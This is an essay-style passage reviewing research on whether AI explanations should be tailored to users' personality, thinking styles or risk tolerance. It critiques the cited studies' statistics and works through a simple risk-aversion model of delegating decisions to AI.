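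In that experiment, people with higher need for cognition scores were more confident, but the high group was no more accurate than the low group. If the same were true of loan officers, those high in need for cognition would tend to overrate themselves compared with their colleagues, and would keep files they should delegate. They might then gain the most from an explanation that made them doubt their own judgement, as the explanations in *Knowing (Not) to Know* did for many finance workers.

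But their confidence might also make them the hardest to influence. Existing studies don't show which is more likely. *Knowing (Not) to Know* measured delegation but didn't report results by need for cognition, and participants in the studies that measured need for cognition couldn't delegate the decision. Someone could repeat the finance experiment with the six-question scale added, though it would need far more than 152 people to detect a difference between the groups.

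## The case against tailoring to individual traits

Researchers have also tried age, gender, experience and personality, any of which might help a bank choose an explanation for a loan officer if need for cognition isn't a reliable guide. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ask whether this search is a "rabbit hole" that distracts from more important differences between users.

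### Why researchers keep looking at traits

Nimmo and colleagues think researchers study traits partly because it is convenient. Recruitment websites supply participants' age and gender, and a short questionnaire adds personality, so researchers may analyse these details just because they have them. Traits are also an easy answer when an AI explanation works for some people and not others. One published result then prompts more studies of the same trait, and prominent researchers have encouraged this by recommending that explanations suit the user.

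This might explain why the studies exist, but it doesn't show that traits are unimportant. To test whether they are, Nimmo and colleagues gave 149 people 20 minutes to check online comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME picked out the ten words that most influenced the label, and a bar chart showed their weights. In one comment, "bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and the next word 0.030. Participants could correct the label or change the weights.

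The researchers had already recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and scores on five personality traits: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards unstable emotions). Afterwards, participants took a 15-point test of how the system worked and rated their own trust and understanding.

Only age and openness were clearly related to the test scores. When the analysis included both, scores were about 1.1 points lower for people 20 years older and about half a point lower for each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The characteristics were poor predictors of people's trust, their sense of understanding or how actively they looked for the AI's mistakes.

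People's ratings of their own understanding were also almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.014), so a system that adapted to those ratings would have been relying on almost no information about how well people did.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and that designers should first tailor explanations to larger groups defined by role, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators.

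The study measured personality fairly crudely, using a questionnaire that had only two statements per trait and is known to measure openness poorly. More open people seemed to trust the system less, which the researchers found so odd that they wondered whether they had measured something other than openness. The study compared eight characteristics with four outcomes, so one or two relationships would probably look significant by chance. The result for age (p = 0.005) is therefore more convincing than the one for openness (p = 0.026). Almost all participants rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 out of 10, so the study can't show whether experts differ from beginners.

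Even a solid result for age would be of little use to designers because, as Nimmo and colleagues point out, nobody knows what an explanation for older users should look like. They also doubt that people will fill in a long questionnaire for a system they use once, though this matters less for a loan officer who uses the same system every day.

### A second study with better measures

In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) tried to check these results with more careful measurement. They used a 44-statement personality questionnaire and tested people's knowledge of machine learning instead of relying only on self-ratings. Of the 252 people who took the first survey, 149 scored at least 50% on the knowledge test and completed the experiment, which happens to be the same number as in the earlier study. It had four steps:

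1. Participants looked at eight people from 1994 US census data and judged whether each earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and occupation.
2. They read about an AI that made the same prediction, and rated their trust in it.
3. They judged the same eight people again, this time with the AI's prediction and a SHAP chart. The researchers didn't tell them that the cases were the same.
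4. They rated their trust again.

The AI was about 88% accurate overall, but the researchers picked eight borderline cases, and it was right on only four of them. On average, participants changed 34% of their answers in the second round. Reliance was inappropriate in 22% of cases, meaning that someone abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one or kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

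The first analysis used linear models, which assume that each extra point on a trait has the same effect. Demographics, experience and personality didn't reliably predict any of the outcomes when analysed separately. When Khadar and colleagues combined them, they found little except that people who did better on the knowledge test were slightly more confident in the AI.

They then tried generalized additive models, which replace the straight lines with curves. In simplified form, the two kinds of model are:

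$$\text{linear: } y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$$

$$\text{additive: } y = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $y$ is an outcome such as the change in trust, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two of the person's characteristics. Each $f$ is a curve that the software fits to the data, and $f_{12}$ lets the effect of one characteristic depend on the other.

In this analysis, as conscientiousness rose, the change in confidence between the two rounds rose sharply, dipped and rose again slightly. Neuroticism interacted with hours of experience in predicting the change in trust (p = 0.003). Openness interacted with hours of experience in predicting the change in people's confidence in their answers (p = 0.015) and their average confidence in the AI (p = 0.047).

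Khadar and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have missed such patterns because they measured people too narrowly and tested only for linear relationships. That is possible, but the patterns need replication. The researchers looked for curved relationships after linear tests had found little, and they rightly call the analysis exploratory. Twelve characteristics and five outcomes give 60 pairings even before counting interactions, so about three would look significant by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. A strict correction for 60 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0008, and the smallest in the combined models is 0.003.

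Curves also make it easier to fit chance variation. The software measures a curve's complexity on a scale where a straight line is 1, and the interaction between openness and experience reached 7.6 in the model for change in confidence. A fit that flexible can reflect the peculiarities of a few dozen people. A good replication would fix the shape of the relationship in advance and test whether it predicts new participants' responses.

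Khadar and colleagues suggest that neuroticism could improve or worsen the change in trust, depending on whether people doubt AI or their own knowledge. This explanation is reasonable, but it would fit a result in either direction, so the data don't test it.

The interactions also concern trust and confidence, not whether people followed bad advice. That would have been hard to study anyway with the measure of inappropriate reliance, because someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin in both rounds would score 25% on average, close to participants' 22%. Khadar and colleagues acknowledge that people may have guessed on such difficult cases.

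Participants' written answers suggest that experience may matter more than personality. People with more experience of machine learning more often described leaning towards the AI's opinion (correlations of about 0.3), although the AI was no better than chance on these cases. Because experience changes with use, Khadar and colleagues recommend following people over time and recording how they use explanations, instead of measuring their traits only once.

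### What one kind of explanation can't show

Every participant in the first study saw word weights from LIME, and every participant in the second saw a SHAP chart, so these studies can show that some people did better than others but not that different people need different explanations. The interactions Khadar and colleagues found were between two characteristics of a person, such as neuroticism and experience, not between a characteristic and an explanation.

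Both studies estimate something like $b_2$ (the gap between groups) in the earlier moderation equation, but the case for tailoring depends on $b_3$ (the interaction). If older people understand every explanation less well than younger people do, and by the same amount, knowing a user's age won't help a designer choose between explanations.

The mostly negative results are still some evidence against a large reversal. Suppose half of a bank's officers do 5 points better with a ranked list and the other half do 5 points better with similar past cases. If everyone gets the list, the second half should score lower than the first, unless they are better at the job. A study that finds no difference between the two groups therefore makes a reversal less likely, though only a comparison of the two explanations could rule it out.

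### Studies that varied the explanation

A workshop paper by Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), *The Drawback of Insight*, varied the explanation given with an AI's labels. The researchers showed 224 American adults 60 blurred pictures, each with a label from the AI, and 80% of the labels were correct. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." A second group also saw an empty reason, such as that it looks like a trophy. The third saw a meaningful reason, such as that it has a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Participants rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 7.

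People high in neuroticism and people less comfortable with technology agreed more with the AI when it gave no reason. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. Pias and colleagues recommend withholding explanations from people who are high in neuroticism and uncomfortable with technology.

That recommendation assumes that agreement is good, but one label in five was wrong. A person who reads that a blurred object is circular and hangs from a ribbon may look again and rightly disagree. The paper doesn't separate agreement with correct labels from agreement with wrong ones, so the explanations may have helped the people it recommends withholding them from. A bank that followed this advice could end up with anxious officers approving more of the AI's mistakes.

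The amount of detail doesn't seem to explain the result for neuroticism either. The estimated interaction was −0.13 for meaningful reasons and −0.15 for empty ones, so an empty reason had about the same effect as a useful one. People low in neuroticism agreed about equally whatever they saw. As far as neuroticism is concerned, then, even a designer who only wanted agreement could give everyone the bare label.

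*Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (Farmer and Ho, 2025) used a more useful outcome, whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, in a game where people guess locations with an AI's help. The effect of the explanation's form varied with both openness and experience. This is the right kind of test for tailoring, but such an interaction can occur even when the same form is best for everyone. The paper appeared in a conference's extended abstracts, a format often used for early work, and results for openness have been inconsistent elsewhere.

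*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed comparison, and its results mostly favour a single design. Each of 54 people used a system that recommended videos to students, once with visual explanations and once with the same information as text. The visual version used coloured bands and highlighted words to show how well a video matched the topics a student hadn't understood. With the visual version, people trusted the system more (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and were more satisfied (4.21 against 4.01 out of 5).

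The researchers tested ten personal characteristics against four ratings, and only four of the 40 combinations showed an interaction. Need for cognition and openness showed none. One interaction involved intuitive decision-making, or relying on first impressions. The visual version raised trust by 0.42 points for people low in this style, 0.25 for people in the middle and a negligible 0.07 for people high in it. In the other three interactions, the visual version also helped some people and made no clear difference to others.

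These moderation effects give no reason to tailor, because nobody did reliably worse with the visual version. Six people still said they preferred text, but a button for switching formats would let them choose it. The sample was small for detecting interactions, and Ain and colleagues measured only ratings, so they didn't show whether either version helped students choose better videos.

Researchers often don't compare how different users respond to explanations, even where mistakes could be serious. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose participants differed in medical knowledge or experience, but only five analysed whether this mattered. Two studies looked at other personal characteristics; one found no significant effect, and the other found that easily satisfied people were more satisfied with the explanations.

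### Designing one explanation for a wide range of people

Designers can instead consider different kinds of people when they create an explanation, then give everyone the same one. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, compare this to dropped kerbs, which were built for wheelchair users but also help people with prams or suitcases.

One study looked at a team of AI developers who had used GenderMag to improve a game. Two AI agents played a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, where the winner needed four in a row. One agent estimated its chances of winning, losing and drawing for each square, then scored the square by subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning. Charts showed how these scores changed over the game.

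The developers went through the program from the point of view of "Abi", an imaginary user. Abi combines five of the GenderMag styles described earlier, including caution about unfamiliar technology and a habit of gathering a lot of information before acting. At each step, the developers asked whether Abi would know what to do and could tell if it had worked. They made 13 changes, nine of them to the explanations. Two stood out in participants' comments:

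- Users could point at a square's mark on a chart to see the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing.
- A list of the agent's five highest-scoring options for its previous move stayed on screen.

Hamid and colleagues then recruited 69 people without an AI background, 34 of whom used the original version and 35 the redesigned one. Participants watched three games, predicted the agent's moves and wrote about how it played. The researchers used the written answers to score each person's mental model, or understanding of how the agent worked. For example, participants gained 15 points each time they noted that the agent ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 each time they wrote that it was learning.

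| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Average mental model score | 109 | 129 |
| Average error in predicting moves (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 |
| Women's median mental model score compared with men's | 44 points lower | 24 points lower |

The improvement in mental models was only just significant (p = 0.049) on a one-tailed test that assumed the redesign couldn't do harm. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.10. Participants also earned points each time they repeated a correct idea, so those who wrote more could score higher without understanding more.

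The redesign seems to have made people worse at predicting moves, although this could be chance (p = 0.089). Hamid and colleagues suspect that the list of five moves was the cause. The list described the previous turn, so it was a poor guide once the opponent had changed the situation. On one move where the right square wasn't on the list, 20 of the 34 people with the original version predicted correctly, compared with 8 of the 35 with the redesign. But only five more people chose a listed square with the redesign than with the original, so the list can't explain the whole difference.

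The gap between women's and men's scores fell by 45%, from 44 points to 24. Women did significantly better with the redesign, and men did slightly but not significantly better. However, the study had only 36 women and 28 men across both versions, and Hamid and colleagues don't report a test of whether the gap changed. A difference of 20 points between medians from groups this small could easily be due to chance.

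The redesign also probably didn't work by helping a group that had done poorly with the original. People whose thinking styles were mostly like Abi's averaged 113 with the original version, slightly above the overall average of 109. With the redesign they averaged 141, compared with 129 overall, so they seem to have moved further ahead. Thinking style therefore probably doesn't explain why women scored lower with the original.

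### Inclusive design or tailoring

Inclusive design has a large practical advantage because it uses thinking styles only during development. The loan officer wouldn't have to fill in a questionnaire, the bank wouldn't need to store her scores, and the system couldn't put her in the wrong group. One design can also suit people with different habits. In the game, for example, people who want the exact percentages can see them by pointing at the chart.

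Some improvements may help with many kinds of explanation and many kinds of people. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested seven types of explanatory chart and found that adding text written by a language model made people feel they understood every type better. How much the text helped depended on how often people used explanation tools, which a designer could simply ask them.

But a shared design exposes every user to its mistakes. The list of five moves stayed on every user's screen, including users who would never have asked for it. Tailoring could limit such a mistake to one group, but the designer would have to test several versions, each with fewer users. Testing one version thoroughly is easier, provided the test measures the right thing. A test based only on mental model scores would have missed the possible harm to people's predictions.

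Hamid and colleagues argue that people don't always need to predict what an AI will do. A car buyer may need to know when a self-driving car will brake for a pedestrian, but not which route it will take. They add that prediction would have mattered in their game if participants had been deciding whether to let the agent play for them. By that standard, the redesign may have taught people more about the agent but left them less prepared to decide whether to delegate to it.

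No study here compared an inclusive design with explanations tailored to each person, so tailoring might still do better for some tasks. Hamid and colleagues compared their redesign only with the version it replaced. But tailoring should be tested against a single explanation that designers have already improved for a wide range of users. The visual explanations in the student study suggest that tailoring to a trait score can add little after such improvements.

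## Whether risk tolerance changes the effect

Handing a decision to an AI is partly a gamble, so a person's willingness to take risks might matter more than her personality or thinking style. A simple economic model of such choices predicts that the same explanation can change a cautious person's decision but not a bold person's. Few experiments have come close to testing this.

### What theory predicts

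In the model, a person values an uncertain option at its average payoff minus a penalty for uncertainty:

$$V = \mu - \frac{r}{2}\sigma^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average payoff she expects, $\sigma^2$ is the variance she perceives (how widely the payoff could vary around that average), and $r$ is her risk aversion. If $r$ is zero, she cares only about the average. The higher $r$ is, the more of that average she will give up for a predictable result.

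Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user who does a task herself gets an average payoff of 9 with a variance of 4. The AI's average payoff is 10, but she doesn't know how it works and perceives a variance of 16. An explanation then lowers the perceived variance to 6 without changing the average.

| Value of each option | Bold person ($r = 0.1$) | Cautious person ($r = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task herself | 8.8 | 8.0 |
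| Delegating, before the explanation | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Delegating, after the explanation | 9.7 | 8.5 |

The bold person delegates with or without the explanation. The cautious person delegates only after seeing it, so risk tolerance moderates the explanation's effect.

The explanation changes the decision only for people in a middle range of caution. Before the explanation, delegating is better if $10 - 8r > 9 - 2r$, which means $r$ is below about 0.17. Afterwards, it is better if $10 - 3r > 9 - 2r$, which means $r$ is below 1. Only people between those two values switch to delegating. Someone with an $r$ of 1.2 keeps the task both times, because she values doing it herself at 6.6 and delegating it at 0.4 before the explanation and 6.4 after. A study that looks for a steady trend from bold to cautious people could miss this pattern.

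An explanation that reveals uncertainty can instead make the cautious person delegate less. Suppose a one-sentence summary made the AI look dependable, with a variance of 6, but the full version shows that the variance is 16. The cautious person would delegate after reading the summary but keep the task after reading the full version. The bold person would delegate in both cases. So a designer who knows only that an officer is cautious can't predict whether more explanation will make her delegate more or less.

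Caution can also lead to more delegation. If the AI's average were 8.8, slightly below the person's own, but its variance only 1, the bold person would value delegating at 8.75 and keep the task. The cautious person would value delegating at 8.55, above the 8 she gets from doing the task herself, and delegate. An explanation can make people less sure of themselves, as it did for the real estate agents. If it raised the variance the cautious person perceives in her own work from 4 to 14, she would value doing the task herself at 5.5 and prefer even the unexplained AI, at 6.

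The formula is a simplification, partly because it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. It also includes risk tolerance, which doesn't affect the best choice in every task. If an answer is either right or wrong and every right answer earns the same reward, everyone, however cautious, should choose whoever is more likely to be right. Risk tolerance matters when some mistakes are worse than others. A bank, for example, can lose far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one.

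### The closest test of delegation

A direct test would randomly vary the explanation, measure risk tolerance, record what people delegate, and check whether the explanation affects cautious people differently. No published experiment seems to have reported all of this. Several, including the real estate study, used risk aversion only as a control, which doesn't test whether risk aversion changes the explanation's effect.

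*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) comes closest. Its 330 participants were each given 30 cases, including skin images that might show cancer, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each case, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AIs without seeing its answer first. Either three, six or nine of the AIs were what the paper calls lemons, which were usually wrong. The rest were right about 90% of the time.

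The researchers also varied what people could learn about each AI before they chose one. Some saw only its name, while others saw its accuracy in tests, which exposed about two-thirds of the lemons. A group of 30, who faced nine lemons and one good AI, also saw the quality of the data behind each AI, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

Participants had rated their general willingness to take risks from 1 to 10. These ratings didn't explain how often they delegated, although people more willing to take risks tended to get fewer answers right. The main analysis includes the rating as one of several personal characteristics but doesn't report whether information about the AIs affected cautious and bold people differently.

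The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of risk tolerance. A correct answer earned 30 coins and a wrong one earned nothing, so even a very cautious person did best by choosing whoever was more likely to be right. The result might change if some mistakes had worse consequences than others.

The information did affect delegation in other ways. Accuracy labels made people better at avoiding low-quality AIs ("lemons") without detectably changing how often they delegated. Full information raised the odds of delegating to about 3.6 times the odds when people saw only names. But people with full information delegated only 57.7% of cases, although they could always pick an AI that was right about 90% of the time. The labels showed how good each AI was but gave no reasons for its answers, so they resemble the error rate on the loan officer's screen more than the ranked list.

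### Evidence from investing

Robo-advisors are online services that build and manage investment portfolios automatically. They are a natural place to look for an effect of risk tolerance because customers invest real money and usually answer questions about risk beforehand.

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a French robo-advisor. New customers filled in a questionnaire about their finances, plans and attitude to risk. The service then recommended a risk level from 2 to 10. Level 2 put 70% of the money in a low-risk fund that protects the capital, and level 10 put everything in shares. Customers could accept the recommended level or choose another. Some also saw a chart that explained the recommendation by showing how long typical customers at that level planned to invest, how likely they were to need the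 money early, how they felt about risk and how much they could afford.

The chart made almost no difference. Customers accepted the recommended level in 55.3% of contracts with the chart and 54.6% without it (p = 0.67). The trial covered 4,645 contracts, enough to rule out a large average effect. The plausible range runs from a fall in acceptance of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5. But Boulu-Reshef and colleagues report that an experiment from five years earlier, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), found that explanations could increase the use of a financial AI and preserve trust after it made errors.

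In the French trial, acceptance varied widely between risk levels, but in almost the same way with and without the chart. Acceptance was about 80% to 90% at levels 2 to 6 and under 40% at level 9. If the chart had strongly affected cautious customers but not bold ones, we might expect the two patterns to differ. But each level also reflected income, savings and plans, and the researchers didn't test attitude to risk separately.

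In 448 contracts, customers chose a safer level than the service recommended, which suggests they were cautious. Among those using a computer, those who saw the chart moved further towards safety than those who didn't, but this difference was no longer significant once Boulu-Reshef and colleagues accounted for whether people had used the platform before.

The researchers analysed only people who had signed a contract, and so had already decided to let the service manage their money. This is a larger limitation for anyone interested in delegation, because the results can't show whether the chart persuaded some cautious visitors to sign up or put others off. The chart also described typical customers, not how far the portfolio might fall in a bad year, so it may have done little to change how uncertain the investment seemed.

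In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how much 400 employees in South Korea relied on an AI's advice. Participants divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their choices. A simulation of their final portfolio determined a real bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each person an aggressive or a conservative recommendation, and gave half of them a short paragraph explaining its logic.

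On average, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. The figure was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, but this gap could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The explanation's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 22, so a substantial increase in reliance remains possible.

Participants also rated their risk tolerance from 0 to 10, but the published analysis uses it only as a control variable. Choi and colleagues plan to release their data, so someone could test whether the explanation affected cautious people differently. That test would need far more people than the overall comparison, which was already imprecise with 400 participants.

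After the task in the pension study, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. People with this mistaken belief moved about 14% of the way towards the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else, although some may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify ignoring the advice. The model depends on the risk a person perceives, so an explanation that corrected such a mistake could change their decision without changing their risk tolerance.

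A much smaller study, *Barriers to Robo-Advisor Adoption Among Young Investors* (Burdila, 2025), surveyed 51 people aged 18 to 29 who had invested before but had never used a robo-advisor. Neither an explanatory video nor risk tolerance, measured by choices in an investment game, reliably predicted whether they intended to use one in the next six months, but trust in the algorithm did. With so few participants, the study could detect only large effects, and intending to use a service is weaker evidence than investing money through it.

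### How cautious people experience AI products

The GenderMag researchers have studied attitudes to risk on a larger scale, but with a different outcome. Anderson and colleagues reanalysed 16 experiments in which a total of 1,016 people judged AI features in office software such as PowerPoint and Google Slides. The products either followed or broke one of 18 published design guidelines, which include making clear how often the system may make mistakes and letting users find out why it did what it did.

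An earlier analysis of the same experiments found that people generally preferred products that followed the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues then separated risk-averse from risk-tolerant users, and did the same for the other four GenderMag styles. They report 112 patterns that weren't visible in the combined results.

This is reasonable evidence that a product can suit bold users better than cautious ones. The number 112 is less impressive than it sounds, because five styles in 16 experiments make 80 combinations, each with several ratings. With this method, a chance difference between two gaps can also look like an effect of the guideline, as in the earlier example of a gap that "closed".

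The study can't show whether risk tolerance changes delegation, because participants described their experience of products and didn't hand over a task with consequences. Their GenderMag scores also mainly reflect attitudes to risk with technology, not with money.

### When the AI takes risks for someone

An AI that acts for a person also has to decide how much risk to take. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can pass on their own attitude to risk. They had 296 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Later the participants made 13 new choices themselves, which the researchers compared with the AI's. The researchers analyzed results from 267 people after excluding those whose instructions were uninformative or contained pasted text.

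| What Claude Opus 4.5 knew about the person | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Past choices were a slightly better guide than instructions, and two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the instructions. The instructions seem to have been less effective because of how they were written. When Claude described each person's preferences based on her earlier choices, an AI that followed this description matched 73% of her new choices.

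Participants also had to choose which of the two AIs would act for them, the one with their instructions or the one with their past choices. They couldn't refuse to delegate. Among people for whom one AI was more accurate, 56% picked that one, which isn't reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.13). Most people chose the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the main problem was their mistaken beliefs about the AIs. An explanation might have helped, for example by showing what each AI would choose in a few new lotteries, but Ellis and Huang didn't test any explanations.

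The experiment also suggests that a single risk score leaves out a lot. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger one. Under standard theory, she should still prefer the smaller prize, but many people switch. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one pair of choices that was inconsistent in this or a similar way. Some of these inconsistencies may have been careless mistakes, but the AI also matched these people's later choices less often, particularly when it had only their instructions.

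People may not want an AI to copy their attitude to risk. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues in which investors could delegate to human experts or an algorithm. They delegated most often to the algorithm, and they wanted whoever invested for them to take more risk than they thought they had taken themselves. People inclined to shift blame also delegated more, which fits the idea that a cautious loan officer might hand over a doubtful file to avoid blame.

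A person's risk tolerance may matter less than whether she thinks the AI's level of risk suits her. Streich (2023), in *Risk Preference Elicitation and Financial Advice Taking*, compared ways of measuring investors' risk preferences. People were much more likely to delegate to an advisory tool if they thought its suggested risk profile suited them. A useful explanation might therefore show how much risk the AI would take and let the person correct it.

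### The risk of the task

The same person may be willing to let an AI book a flight but not change her medication. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. The tasks covered nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. People were more willing to automate communication and travel than tasks involving physical health, mental health or their work.

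Everyone judged tasks in all nine areas, so the differences between areas can't come from cautious people answering about health and bold people answering about travel. The stakes alone may not explain them, because health tasks are also more private and personal than booking a flight, and people who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. Wheeler and colleagues asked for preferences about imagined tasks, so people might delegate more or less in practice.

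In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some oversight or the final decision. So when a task is risky, people may be choosing where to stop and check more than whether to delegate. For example, a traveller could let an agent search for flights and compare prices, but approve the purchase herself because the ticket is non-refundable.

The model shows why personal caution and the stakes of a task are easy to confuse. Suppose every payoff becomes $s$ times as large. The average also becomes $s$ times as large, but the variance becomes $s^2$ times as large:

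$$V = s\mu - \frac{r}{2}s^2\sigma^2 = s\left(\mu - \frac{rs}{2}\sigma^2\right)$$

Multiplying the stakes by five therefore has the same effect on the choice as multiplying a person's risk aversion by five. The bold person from the illustration, with an $r$ of 0.1, would now value doing the task herself at 40. She would value the AI at 30 before the explanation and 42.5 after it. The explanation made no difference to her decision at ordinary stakes, but now it switches her from doing the task herself to using the AI, as it did for the cautious person.

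This assumes that the user bears the consequences and stays equally averse to risk as the amounts grow. A loan officer may worry more about her job than about the bank's money, so a loan five times as large might not feel five times as serious to her.

### Matching the person or the stakes

A system could use a person's risk tolerance to decide what the AI does or how it explains itself. The case for using it to decide what the AI does is much stronger when the person is investing their own money. Two investors with the same savings can reasonably want different portfolios, and a robo-advisor that ignored this would serve one of them badly.

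A loan officer risks the bank's money and the applicant's prospects rather than her own. If the system fitted its explanations to each officer's risk tolerance, two applicants with identical files might get different decisions depending on which officer reviewed them. The bank should decide how much risk it will accept and apply the same policy to every officer.

Under the model, there is little reason to fit explanations to risk tolerance, even when the person bears the risk herself. In the first illustration, if the explanation is accurate, the cautious person gains 0.5 by delegating instead of doing the task herself. The bold person neither gains nor loses, because she would have delegated anyway. So risk tolerance changes how much the explanation helps, but everyone can have the same explanation.

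Reading takes time, so it might make sense not to show bold people an explanation that won't change their decision. If we subtract 0.2 for reading time, the cautious person still gains a net 0.3, while the bold person loses 0.2. But at five times the stakes, the bold person would gain 2.5 from the same explanation, far more than the 0.2 lost to reading it. A system that hid it from her because of her personality would withhold it on the decisions where it would help her most.

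A company that wanted more customers to delegate could also fit explanations to risk tolerance to persuade them, giving cautious people a reassuring summary that leaves out the uncertainty. In the second illustration, the cautious person would then value the AI at 8.5 and delegate, although its true value to her is 6 and doing the task herself is worth 8. She would lose 2 by trusting the summary, while the bold person, who cares less about uncertainty, would lose nothing because delegating is right for her anyway.

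High ratings for matched explanations, such as those the risk-tolerant software engineers gave, wouldn't ease this worry because they don't show that anyone understood the risks better.

Small changes to a questionnaire can also alter risk-tolerance scores. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports a randomised trial with about 10,000 investors at a Chinese robo-advisor. Changing the order of the answers in its questionnaire changed people's risk scores and affected their investment decisions. A system that used the same scores to choose explanations could give two equally cautious people different information because their forms listed the answers in a different order.

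The size of a loan or the price of a ticket is easier to measure than a user's risk tolerance, so the stakes are a better starting point for choosing how much explanation to show. The stakes still depend partly on the person, since losing $5,000 is worse for someone with $6,000 in savings than for someone with $600,000. A robo-advisor would need to know about users' savings, but it already asks about those, and the answer is more reliable than a rating of how bold someone feels.
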